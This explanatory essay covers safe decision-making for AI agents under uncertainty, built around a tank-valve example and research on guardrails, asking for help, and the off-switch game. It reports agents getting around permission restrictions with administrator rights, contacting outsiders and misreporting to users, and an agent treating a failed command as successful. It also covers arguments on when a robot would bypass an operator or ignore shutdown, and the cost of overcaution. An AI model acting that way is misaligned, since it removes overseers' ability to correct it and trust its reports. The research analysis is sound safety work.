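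If the first test shows no rise, the probability of a refit falls to 3.2 per cent. Opening the valve is then better than holding, but a second test is better than either. If the two results are independent under each explanation, planning for this second test raises the agent's expected payoff from −0.08 to 0.21. It also cuts the agent's chance of opening a refitted valve from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

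### Averaging over the explanations

These comparisons average over the agent's models. The value of an action a after an observation o is

Σ P(h | o) × U(a, h),

where U(a, h) is the payoff of the action if hypothesis h is true and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The agent never has to choose one explanation, so it can keep its doubts and still act.

Averaging also makes the agent less sensitive to how its designer divides the possibilities. Splitting the open-inlet explanation into two equally probable cases makes the refit the most probable explanation, so an agent that acts only on the most probable explanation would switch from opening the valve to holding without any new evidence. The average stays the same as long as opening the valve has the same value in both cases.

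However, the average depends on the agent's probabilities. If its prior for a refit were 0.0002, a hundredth of the correct figure, it would put the probability of a refit at 0.6 per cent after the first rise. It would then calculate an expected payoff of 0.866 for opening and 0.869 for testing and be almost indifferent, although the true expected payoff of opening would still be −7.24.

### Guarding against the worst plausible model

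Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose judging each action by the most cautious theory that is still plausible. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data, one of which is right. A vote could fail because the correct member may be in the minority. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it cannot underestimate the true probability.

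Real theories are not equally plausible, so the agent needs a rule for which ones to consider. It lists them from most to least probable and keeps theory i if

P(i | D) ≥ α × (sum of P(j | D) for i and every theory above it),

where D is the data so far and α is a number between 0 and 1. A lower α keeps more theories and makes the agent more cautious. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list at every step. The true probability of harm then never exceeds the highest probability among the remaining theories.

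The proof relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the reciprocal of a true theory's posterior does not increase on average when that theory generates the data. The probability that the theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. For example, if somebody has refitted the tank's valve and the agent's prior for this was 0.02, the agent's posterior for it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever falling below 0.001.

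For this level of protection, a tank agent would set α just below 0.001. After the first rise, the refit hypothesis is still on its list, and opening the valve is certain to do damage under that hypothesis, so the agent is not allowed to open it. The refit hypothesis is still on the list after two tests without a rise, at 0.16 per cent, and drops off only after a third. An agent that averages over the hypotheses would open the valve after the second test, so the extra caution here requires little more than one additional test.

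The cautious rule also works better with the prior of 0.0002. After the first rise, the refit has a probability of 0.6 per cent, which is enough to keep it on the list, so the agent is still not allowed to open the valve. The formal guarantee would not cover this case, though, because that would require an α below 0.00001.

The guarantee assumes that the agent can calculate its posteriors exactly and that its prior gives the true theory some probability. It therefore doesn't cover a refit if all the agent's theories assume fixed causal laws. A theory can include a dynamics shift, since it can describe a whole sequence of observations, but only if the designer or a learning method has put one there.

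Bengio and Cohen's team tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever had known features and a hidden average reward, and a reward above a set threshold made the machine explode and ended the episode. The agent could make up to 25 pulls per episode and learned from each reward. Before each pull, a guardrail rejected any lever whose estimated probability of causing an explosion exceeded a limit.

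The results depended strongly on α. When α was near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every lever, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. When α was near 1, the guardrail rejected few levers and the agent often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore does not show that worst-case planning is generally better than averaging, and the designer still has to choose α.

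A limit on the risk of each action may also permit a high total risk. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 per cent. As Bengio and colleagues point out, 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk would lead to an explosion about 93 per cent of the time. A tank agent that adjusts its valve hundreds of times a day would need a far lower limit per action, or a limit on total risk.

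### Keeping plans within familiar states

Without a list of theories to compare, an agent with a learned world model can still plan cautiously. Jing and Boularias add a penalty for unfamiliar states to the cost of each plan:

cost = distance from the goal + w × (sum of the novelty scores of the predicted states).

The novelty score comes from a separate network that compresses and reconstructs the world model's internal description of a scene. This network learns from the same images as the world model, so it reconstructs unfamiliar states badly. The weight w controls how strongly the planner avoids such states.

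The experiments used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes small particles, pushes a rope or moves a cloth. The world model was deliberately trained on little data to make it imperfect. The table shows how far the final arrangement was from the goal, so lower numbers are better.

| Task | No penalty | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
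| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

With the best weight for each task, the penalty reduced the distance by 7 per cent for particles, 27 per cent for the rope and 42 per cent for the cloth. Each figure averages only five scenes, and choosing the best of four weights after seeing the results makes the method look somewhat better than it would on a new task. The smallest penalty made the particle results worse, while the largest removed much of the improvement for the rope. Jing and Boularias suggest that too large a penalty outweighs the goal.

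This method protects an agent from gaps in its experience, but it may not help after a dynamics shift. The tank agent's old world model predicts that opening the relief valve will lower the pressure, as the agent has seen thousands of times. Because the predicted state is familiar, the method doesn't penalize the plan, even though the valve now feeds the tank. The agent would have to detect the shift from its prediction errors and stop trusting the model's predictions for that valve.

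### Tests that can be undone

A useful test is likely to give different results under the rival explanations and does little harm under any of them. Ideally, the agent can also undo it. Opening the valve slightly limits the harm but is not fully reversible, because if the valve feeds the tank, shutting it stops the flow but does not remove what has already entered.

Software agents can often run safer tests. An agent can list the contents of a folder before moving files into it, or copy a file and check the copy before deleting the original. Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, has a feature that saves a snapshot of a project before an approved tool changes its files (*Checkpointing*). The user can then restore the files and the earlier conversation.

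Other actions cannot be undone. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classes making payments, publishing or changing infrastructure without human confirmation as a particularly consequential type of error. Restoring the old state may not be enough, since deleting a leaked document does not remove the copies other people have made. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore treats getting from a harmful state back to a safe one as a problem in its own right, and finds that what people want from a recovery depends on the context.

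### The cost of caution

One objection to all these methods is that caution can stop an agent from acting, because almost any action could do harm under some theory. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that a harmless action will do harm. They leave open how to limit the resulting overcaution.

Holding also has consequences, so an agent should not assume that it is safe. In the gambling experiment, an episode ended if the guardrail rejected every lever, but the tank will still be there if its agent rejects every option. If holding leads to a loss of c, it beats opening only when the probability of a refit is above (1 + c) ÷ 21. At 39 per cent, opening becomes the better option once that loss exceeds 7.24, which could happen if the pressure kept rising.

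An agent is less likely to become paralyzed when it compares the possible losses from all its options and can run low-risk tests. With the original payoffs, the averaging agent opens the valve after two tests without a rise, and the worst-case agent opens it after three. If no test is safe and every option looks bad, an agent may be able to ask an operator.

Blunt restrictions can also interfere with necessary actions. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write code to operate apps, where a program can fail after some of its commands have already taken effect. They calculated what would have happened if the system had flagged every command identical to an earlier successful one. This would have caught every harmful command in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 episodes, 23 of which involved no harm, it would also have flagged commands that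 the task required. For example, an agent that has emptied a shopping basket may need to add the same product again.

### Unsafe responses to harmless errors

Current agents often go wrong in the opposite direction. Adaptation benchmarks mainly measure whether an agent finishes its task, but in *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do along the way. They gave agents ordinary requests, such as summarising a file or analysing data on a web page, and introduced one of seven errors. The errors, which were not meant to mislead the agents, included missing files and web pages, missing software, denied permissions and limits on how often a site would answer.

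The main study combined four agent systems with eight models: six OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20. A smaller pilot used Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The researchers and several language models developed a list of 13 unsafe behaviours, and a language model then graded each run for these behaviours. A run counted as a meltdown if it contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity.

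Meltdowns occurred in 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with an error, or 64.9 per cent. Without the Claude Code pilot, the figure was 1,244 of 1,920, or 64.8 per cent. The behaviours fell into five broad types:

- searching far beyond what the task required
- giving the user a misleading report
- contacting outsiders without permission
- weakening or getting around security restrictions
- obtaining or revealing private information.

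Every run counted in the rate contained an error, so the rate doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. It also depends on which runs the researchers chose. About 43 per cent involved a missing web page, and about 46 per cent used GPT-5. The grading covered plans and failed attempts as well as completed actions, so preparing an unrequested email could count even if the agent never sent it. But most plans led to attempts. With GPT-5, between 74 and 98 per cent did, depending on the agent system, and between 58 and 85 per cent of the attempts succeeded.

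Agents told the user about only half of these behaviours, so someone who read only the final report would often not know that anything needed fixing.

An agent could correctly identify the obstacle and still act unsafely. In one run, an agent lacked permission to read a file, found that it had administrator rights and used them without asking. This exposed the protected value along with unrelated secrets. A better causal model would not have prevented this, because the agent had correctly understood that a permission was blocking it. It needed to give more weight to the possible consequences of bypassing the restriction.

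More reasoning did not make meltdowns less frequent either, although it had helped GPT-5.4-mini adapt to changed tasks. Five of the 13 behaviours, including wider searching and getting around access limits, became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Jha and colleagues ran fewer trials with models other than GPT-5, so this trend is less certain than the overall rate.

Errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with meltdowns were longer on average than other runs with errors. The researchers suggest stopping an agent that takes many more steps than its task normally needs. This would prevent some harm but would also stop agents that were recovering safely. Length itself may not cause the unsafe behaviour, since an agent that searches more widely also takes more steps.

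### Mistaking what a failed action did

An agent can also do harm because it is wrong about what its last action achieved. When a program fails halfway, the agent sees an error and may rewrite and rerun the whole program, even though the earlier commands worked. Trofimov and Novikov examined recorded runs on AppWorld in which this happened without deliberate interference. Harmful actions followed in 30 of the 143 confirmed cases whose outcome they could determine. They estimated a rate of 24.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 15.6 to 34.4) after adjusting for how they had sampled older and newer models.

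In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated something it had already done, such as placing an order. In the others, it deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as buying the wrong product. All 30 violations remained at the end of the run. Some of the new mistakes might have happened without the error, so the study does not show that the failed program caused all the harm. Also, nearly all the confirmed cases came from a shopping app.

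Checking the app's current state before rerunning a program is an easy way to test whether the earlier commands worked. Alternatively, the system could hold back all changes until the whole program succeeds. Trofimov and Novikov recommend exploring this but did not test it.

Gemini CLI, a deployed agent, made the reverse mistake in July 2025, apparently treating a failed command as successful. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* summarises a report by Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was using the agent, and links to his account and a record of the session. The agent tried to create a folder, and the command reportedly failed. It then moved his files as if the folder existed, and the moves overwrote all but one of them.

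A Hacker News discussion of Gupta's account, copied on frontpage, quotes the agent's final message. The agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the later moves as successful. This explanation fits Gupta's report, but the agent produced it afterwards, so it isn't independent evidence of the cause.

If the account is correct, the agent could have avoided the loss with a single command, either by checking that the folder existed or by moving one file and looking for it. A snapshot might also have saved the files if it covered the folder and the move commands. The examples in Gemini CLI's documentation are tools that write or replace files, so users who rely on snapshots should first check that the snapshots also cover commands that move or delete files.

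## When to ask a human, and whether to keep deferring

An agent that cannot find a safe test may still be able to ask someone who knows more. Suppose the tank agent can call an operator, who may know whether anyone has worked on the relief valve. Each call takes up her time, so the agent has to decide when one is worthwhile. It also needs a reason to accept an answer it disagrees with, and the usual reason weakens as the agent learns.

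### What an answer is worth

The tank agent gives a refitted valve a probability of 39 per cent. Suppose that asking costs c, and that the operator knows the cause and acts on it. If the valve is as designed, she opens it and the agent gains 1. If somebody has refitted it, she holds and the agent loses 0.5. The expected payoff is

0.607 × 1 − 0.393 × 0.5 − c = 0.41 − c.

Asking is better than holding without asking, which is worth −0.5, if c is below 0.91. It is better than a single cautious test, which is worth −0.08, if c is below 0.49. It is better than the plan that allows a second test, which is worth 0.21, only if c is below 0.20. So even a perfect adviser can be unnecessary when tests are safe and take little effort.

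Real operators make mistakes. With c at 0.2, a single test becomes better than asking once the operator wrongly approves opening a refitted valve more than about 3.8 per cent of the time. Above 9.3 per cent, the agent would do better to hold without asking. Wrong refusals matter much less, because the loss is 1.5 for refusing a safe opening and 19.5 for approving a dangerous one.

An answer is worth most when the agent is undecided between actions. For the tank, opening the valve and holding have equal expected payoffs when the probability of a refit is 7.1 per cent, and a perfect answer is then worth 1.39. An overconfident agent therefore asks too little. After the first rise in pressure, an agent that started with a prior of 0.0002 for a refit would expect a payoff of 0.79 from asking and 0.87 from opening the valve, so it would not ask.

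The AGNI experiments give only indirect evidence about whether language-model agents ask when they should. Telling the agents what had changed helped them, but they had nobody to ask.

### Guarantees for an agent that can ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose mistakes may be irreparable. At each step, the agent observes its situation, then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The agent never learns how risky its own actions were. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's.

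They first prove that the ability to ask is not enough. If the agent's rate of asking falls towards zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and makes the right action in each section independent of the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has no information about at least nine tenths of the sections, so it guesses wrongly on about 45 per cent of steps. Even if a wrong guess has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of finishing the run without one is about 1 in 77,000.

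The agent can do much better under two further assumptions. It must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set must be simple enough to learn from in a setting where mistakes are harmless. The mentor's choices must also carry over to similar situations, a condition called local generalisation:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′).

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π is the mentor's policy and L is a constant. The action the mentor took in situation x′ is therefore nearly as safe in x as the action she would take in x.

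In this algorithm, the agent weights the candidate policies, asks the mentor at random moments, and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor, which limits how many mistakes it makes. To limit how much harm each mistake can do, it also asks whenever its situation is far from every earlier situation in which the mentor, when asked, took the action the agent now proposes.

That result concerns only catastrophe, so an agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to reward in environments with irreversible changes. The paper defines regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. An agent that falls into a trap at the first step therefore incurs regret at every later step. Under some earlier definitions,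 it would count as successful as long as it did as well as possible within the trap.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use Bayesian beliefs instead of distances between situations. Their agent lists its most probable world models until they cover a share β of its total probability. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over that list. To decide whether to hand control to the mentor, it follows these steps:

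1. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities.
2. It calculates how much reward the mentor would obtain in that world.
3. It hands over control if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin.
4. It also hands over control if its own worst-case value is zero, meaning that every policy might lead to no reward at all.

| Result | What it bounds | How often the agent asks |
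|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | The total gap in the probability of avoiding catastrophe falls towards zero | At most about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) times |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The average gap in reward per step falls towards zero | At most about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times |
| Cohen and Hutter, 2020 | The agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and it probably never causes an unprecedented event | With a probability that falls to zero, at no stated rate |

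In the table, T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2025 bound allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, and about 530,000 when n is 10. Under this bound, the agent would need 10,000 times as many steps to cut its rate of asking to a tenth when n is 1, and 10²² times as many when n is 10. The researchers acknowledge that the agent becomes self-sufficient very slowly when n is large, and suggest that starting with existing data could help.

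Their agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current detector can do. A refitted valve makes this problem worse. The mentor's policy is fixed, so the right action in a given situation can change only if the description of the situation changes too. If the description contains only the pressure and the valve positions, the tank looks the same as it did before the refit, so the agent treats it as familiar and opens the valve without asking.

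Cohen and Hutter allow for such changes, because their world models can depend on the whole history. Their safety theorem covers any event that has not yet happened and that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. The designer does not have to describe the event. For a burst tank, the proof uses a world model that matches the true one until the tank bursts and then predicts zero reward forever. While the tank is intact, observations cannot distinguish the two models. If β is close enough to 1, the pessimistic model stays on the list and the agent avoids actions that would burst the tank.

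The probability that the agent ever causes the first burst is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior of the pessimistic model. If that prior is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires a β of at least 0.99999999. An agent this pessimistic may depend on its mentor for a very long time. The theorem does not cover a second burst or one that the mentor causes. In general, the agent also cannot compute its beliefs in a practical amount of time.

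### Asking about something the agent has not thought of

All these mentors demonstrate actions. An expert can also name a possibility the agent has never considered, as somebody might have told the colonial governor about cobra breeding. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that grows barley. One year its crops are deformed, although it chose what it thought were the best grain and fertiliser. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in high temperatures and that fungicide prevents it. The agent has to add a new variable and a new action to its causal model and work out what each affects.

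The agent learns partly from its own trials and asks the expert in three circumstances:

- The expert's pieces of advice seem to contradict each other. The agent asks what differed between the two occasions.
- Its observed rewards do not fit any function of the variables it thinks matter. It asks what else matters.
- It can find no plausible effect of some variable. It asks what that variable affects.

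When the expert names a new variable, the agent revises its model conservatively. If it gave probability P to some set of causes for poor yield, it now gives 0.9 × P to that set and 0.1 × P to the set with the new variable added. This preserves the ratios between its old hypotheses, as reverse Bayesianism requires. The agent cannot find out what value the new variable had in past trials, so it discards the records of those trials but keeps the probabilities it learned from them, giving these the weight of 20 trials.

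The researchers tested the method on ten randomly generated problems with 21 yes-or-no variables, of which the agent initially knew two. The table shows the average reward lost per decision, compared with the best policy, after 3,000 trials and messages. Possible rewards ranged from 0 to 50.

| Agent | Problem where the method did best | Problem where it did worst |
|---|---|---|
| Revises conservatively | 0.34 | 0.97 |
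| Resets its probabilities for each new variable | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Ignores unforeseen possibilities | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Knows every variable from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Conservative revision produced better final policies, but on the first problem it did not increase the total reward earned along the way. More advice did not always help, since each message from the expert used up a turn in which the agent could have earned a reward. On the same problem, an expert who intervened at almost every mistake reduced total reward by 30 per cent, and the agent's final policy was slightly worse.

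Innes and colleagues assume that the expert knows the whole problem and always gives sincere, relevant advice. They also assume that the agent's initial list of variables is incomplete but contains nothing false, and that the problem stays the same. All of these assumptions may be false for a tank operator after a refit.

### The off-switch game

So far the agent has deferred to the human's decisions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when it would choose to do so. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot wants what the human wants but is unsure how much the action is worth to her.

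Let U be the value of the action to the human, with being switched off worth zero. If she always makes the right choice, the benefit of waiting, compared with the robot's best choice on its own, is

Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]},

where E is an expected value. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. If she lets the robot proceed, the action must be good. If she stops it, the action must be bad, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

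The same formula gives the value of asking about the valve. If holding is worth zero, opening is worth 1.5 if the valve is as designed and −19.5 if somebody has refitted it. The table also includes an operator who sometimes makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such an operator as allowing an action worth U with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U ÷ τ)), where a higher τ means more errors. With τ = 1, the operator refuses 18 per cent of safe openings and almost never approves a dangerous one.

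| Probability of a refit | Δ with a perfect operator | Δ with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 7.1% | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| 1% | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | −0.27 |

An agent that puts the probability of a refit below about 1.4 per cent expects to do better by bypassing the imperfect operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this conclusion in some cases. For example, they argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

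Designers cannot solve the problem just by making an agent more uncertain. In the researchers' simulations, an agent that was less certain than its evidence justified was more willing to wait but produced less value, and lost more value when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

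### When the agent misunderstands what the human wants

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders. The robot treats each order as evidence of the human's preferences, then takes the action that is best according to its estimate of those preferences. If its model of the human is correct and it uses the evidence optimally, it does at least as well on average as a robot that obeys every order, and better if the human sometimes gives bad orders. As its estimate improves, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are in fact best.

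The guarantee fails if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. The robot scores each action as a weighted sum of the action's features and tries to learn the human's weights. Milli and colleagues describe three actions whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both of the others, so the robot will not follow an order to take it.

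A tank agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it assumes that outcomes get either steadily better or steadily worse as the relief valve opens. The operator orders it to keep the valve half open because a wider opening would release fumes into a workshop. The agent has no variable for fumes, so in its model either shut or fully open is always at least as good as half open, and it treats her order as an error.

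In their analysis, a robot whose model was missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient, and still did better than blind obedience. They therefore recommend giving the robot a model with more features than it seems to need. They also recommend a maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the preferences that best explain the orders and uses no prior. If any robot of this type would follow the human's first order, a robot using this estimate will too. So if it is inclined to reject a first order, it can suspect that its model is missing a feature, and obey.

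Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes the same objection about shutdown. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's goals by interacting with her. Carey constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. The command is meant to be evidence that the robot's plan is bad. If the plan is good under every reward function the robot considers, the command can't serve as that evidence, and the robot has no reason to obey, just as an agent with fixed causal laws disregards a gauge reading that none of its models allows.

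### An agent with nothing left to learn from the human

A further objection is that even an agent that has learned as well as it can may eventually have no reason to defer. Arbital calls this the "problem of fully updated deference", and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites it under that name. In the off-switch game, the robot waits because it can learn from the human's decision. As it observes more of her decisions, it can predict the next one better and learns less from it. Eventually waiting brings no benefit, and if she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will calculate that waiting does harm.

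This can happen even while the agent is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that cannot learn more about its goal behaves exactly as if the average of its possible goals were its true goal. An agent that is still unsure but expects no further help from the human is in that position. They also point out that the human is the only source of information in their game. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

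One argument against always deferring is that a robot that has correctly learned a human's goals would serve her better by sometimes disobeying. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether such disobedience is a feature, citing Milli and colleagues, or a bug, citing Carey. The answer depends on whether the robot's model is right, which the robot cannot determine from the model itself. Milli and colleagues still conclude that designers should make robots err on the side of obedience until such models are more reliable.

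Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give another reply in a footnote. Even a robot that knows exactly what the human values may lack a fact about the world that she has. This matters for surprising outcomes because an agent can know that the operator wants an intact tank but not know that contractors refitted a valve last week. Every such change gives it a new reason to ask, however much it has learned about her goals. But it will recognize that reason only if it assigns some probability to a change in its causal laws. If it assigns a refit zero probability, the value of a perfect operator's decision in the table is also zero.

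It may also be impossible to learn a person's goals completely by watching her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers two goals where every action that is best under the first is also best under the second. If she takes one of these actions, a robot that assumes she acts optimally cannot become certain which goal she has. For example, if that action is the only best one under the first goal but one of two under the second, a robot that started with even odds moves only to two to one in favour of the first. The paper treats this as a weakness of learning from behaviour. It supports deference only weakly, because the remaining doubt is a reason to wait only if her next decision could reduce it.

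Designers could instead make deference independent of the agent's uncertainty. Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands even if the agent's beliefs and goals contain errors. Such systems would rely on weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly. For the tank, this might be a separate circuit that shuts the relief valve whenever the operator presses a button. The agent's opinion of her judgement would then not matter, provided the agent could not disable the circuit. But Carey also finds difficulties with simple ways of building such guarantees into an agent that learns values. The circuit would also help only if the operator knew when to use it, since shutting the relief valve is the wrong response if the inlet is stuck open.

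### Slow, tired and uninformed operators

An agent deciding whether to ask a human should account for the time it will spend waiting. Suppose the penalty for asking is 0.2 for taking the operator's attention, plus 0.03 for each minute of waiting. A single cautious test is then better than asking if she takes more than about ten minutes to reply, even if she is always right. In a system that changes within seconds, the agent needs a safe way to wait or authority to act before she answers.

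An operator's answers may also get worse as the agent asks more questions. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous because it involves a refitted valve, she may begin to approve requests without checking them. Plaut and colleagues' theorems limit the number of questions but assume a mentor with a fixed policy, so her answers don't become less reliable over time. An agent can help by running its own safe tests first and asking only about cases those tests don't settle.

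The operator may also have missed the change that the agent missed. Suppose she never hears about half of all refits, and approves opening the valve whenever she hasn't heard of one. Her approval then lowers the tank agent's probability of a refit from 39 to 24 per cent. Holding is better than opening whenever that probability is above 7.1 per cent, so the agent should still hold despite her approval. Her approval would justify opening the valve only if she missed fewer than about 12 per cent of refits.

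An agent that declines a permission in this way does not override her. She can still order it to stop, and its extra caution loses at most some production. Ignoring an order to stop is more dangerous, because the agent may be wrong for reasons it cannot represent.

Innes and colleagues' agent asks what differed between two occasions, and the tank agent could similarly ask whether anyone has worked on the valve since it last behaved normally. If it only asks for permission to open the valve, the operator may rely on the same outdated understanding of the plant as the agent. If the operator does not know whether anyone has worked on the valve, the agent can keep waiting while she checks the maintenance log.
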